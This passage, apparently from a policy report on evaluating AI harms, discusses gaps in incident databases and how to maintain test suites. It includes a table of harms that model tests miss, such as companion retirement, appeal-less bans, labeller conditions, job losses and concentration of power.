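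Even rates will miss people who don't complain. Gaikwad notes that incident databases draw mainly on English-language news, so they are less likely to include a harm if its victims speak another language or can't reach a journalist. A faster update cycle would then mostly improve the tests for harms that developers already hear about. Developers could partly compensate by paying community organisations to collect reports in languages and places with suspiciously few.

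When an investigation confirms a harm, the developer can write new tests with the people who reported it. Running these tests on both the old and new models helps the developer tell whether a lower overall score is due to a worse model or harder tests. Keeping some tests unchanged for a year or two also helps. Tests that every model passes can run less often, but deleting them would be risky because a later change could bring the problem back.

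### Harms that model tests cannot measure

A test measures what a model does under certain conditions, but the harm may also depend on many other things. For example, Yu and colleagues note that halving a model's score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the damage. The companion chatbot could pass every test of its individual answers and still leave someone dependent on it after six months of conversation. To detect that dependence, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who don't use the chatbot.

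Other harms do not come from a model's answers at all, so no set of prompts will reveal them.

| Harm | Why a model test misses it | More useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grief when a company retires an AI companion | The company's decision causes it | Interviews with users before and after the change |
| Wrongful bans with no appeal | A test can count wrong decisions but not show whether people can contest them | Records of appeals and how long they take |
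| Poor conditions for data labellers | The work may take place before the model exists | Pay records and confidential interviews |
| Job losses | They depend on employers and the wider economy | Employment and wage statistics |
| Concentration of power | It results from the decisions of many companies and governments | Ownership, market shares and public contracts |

Affected people raised several of these harms, and experts in the Delphi study put concentration of power near the top of their list. A developer that equates its priorities with its evaluation suite will drop them all, however high they ranked. It could instead keep one list of priorities and record what evidence it will collect for each harm, how often, and who has to act on it. For the AI companion, that might mean asking users how much notice they need before a model disappears, and giving it to them. Job losses and concentration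 of power are largely beyond any one developer's control, so governments would have to collect most of the evidence and decide how to respond.
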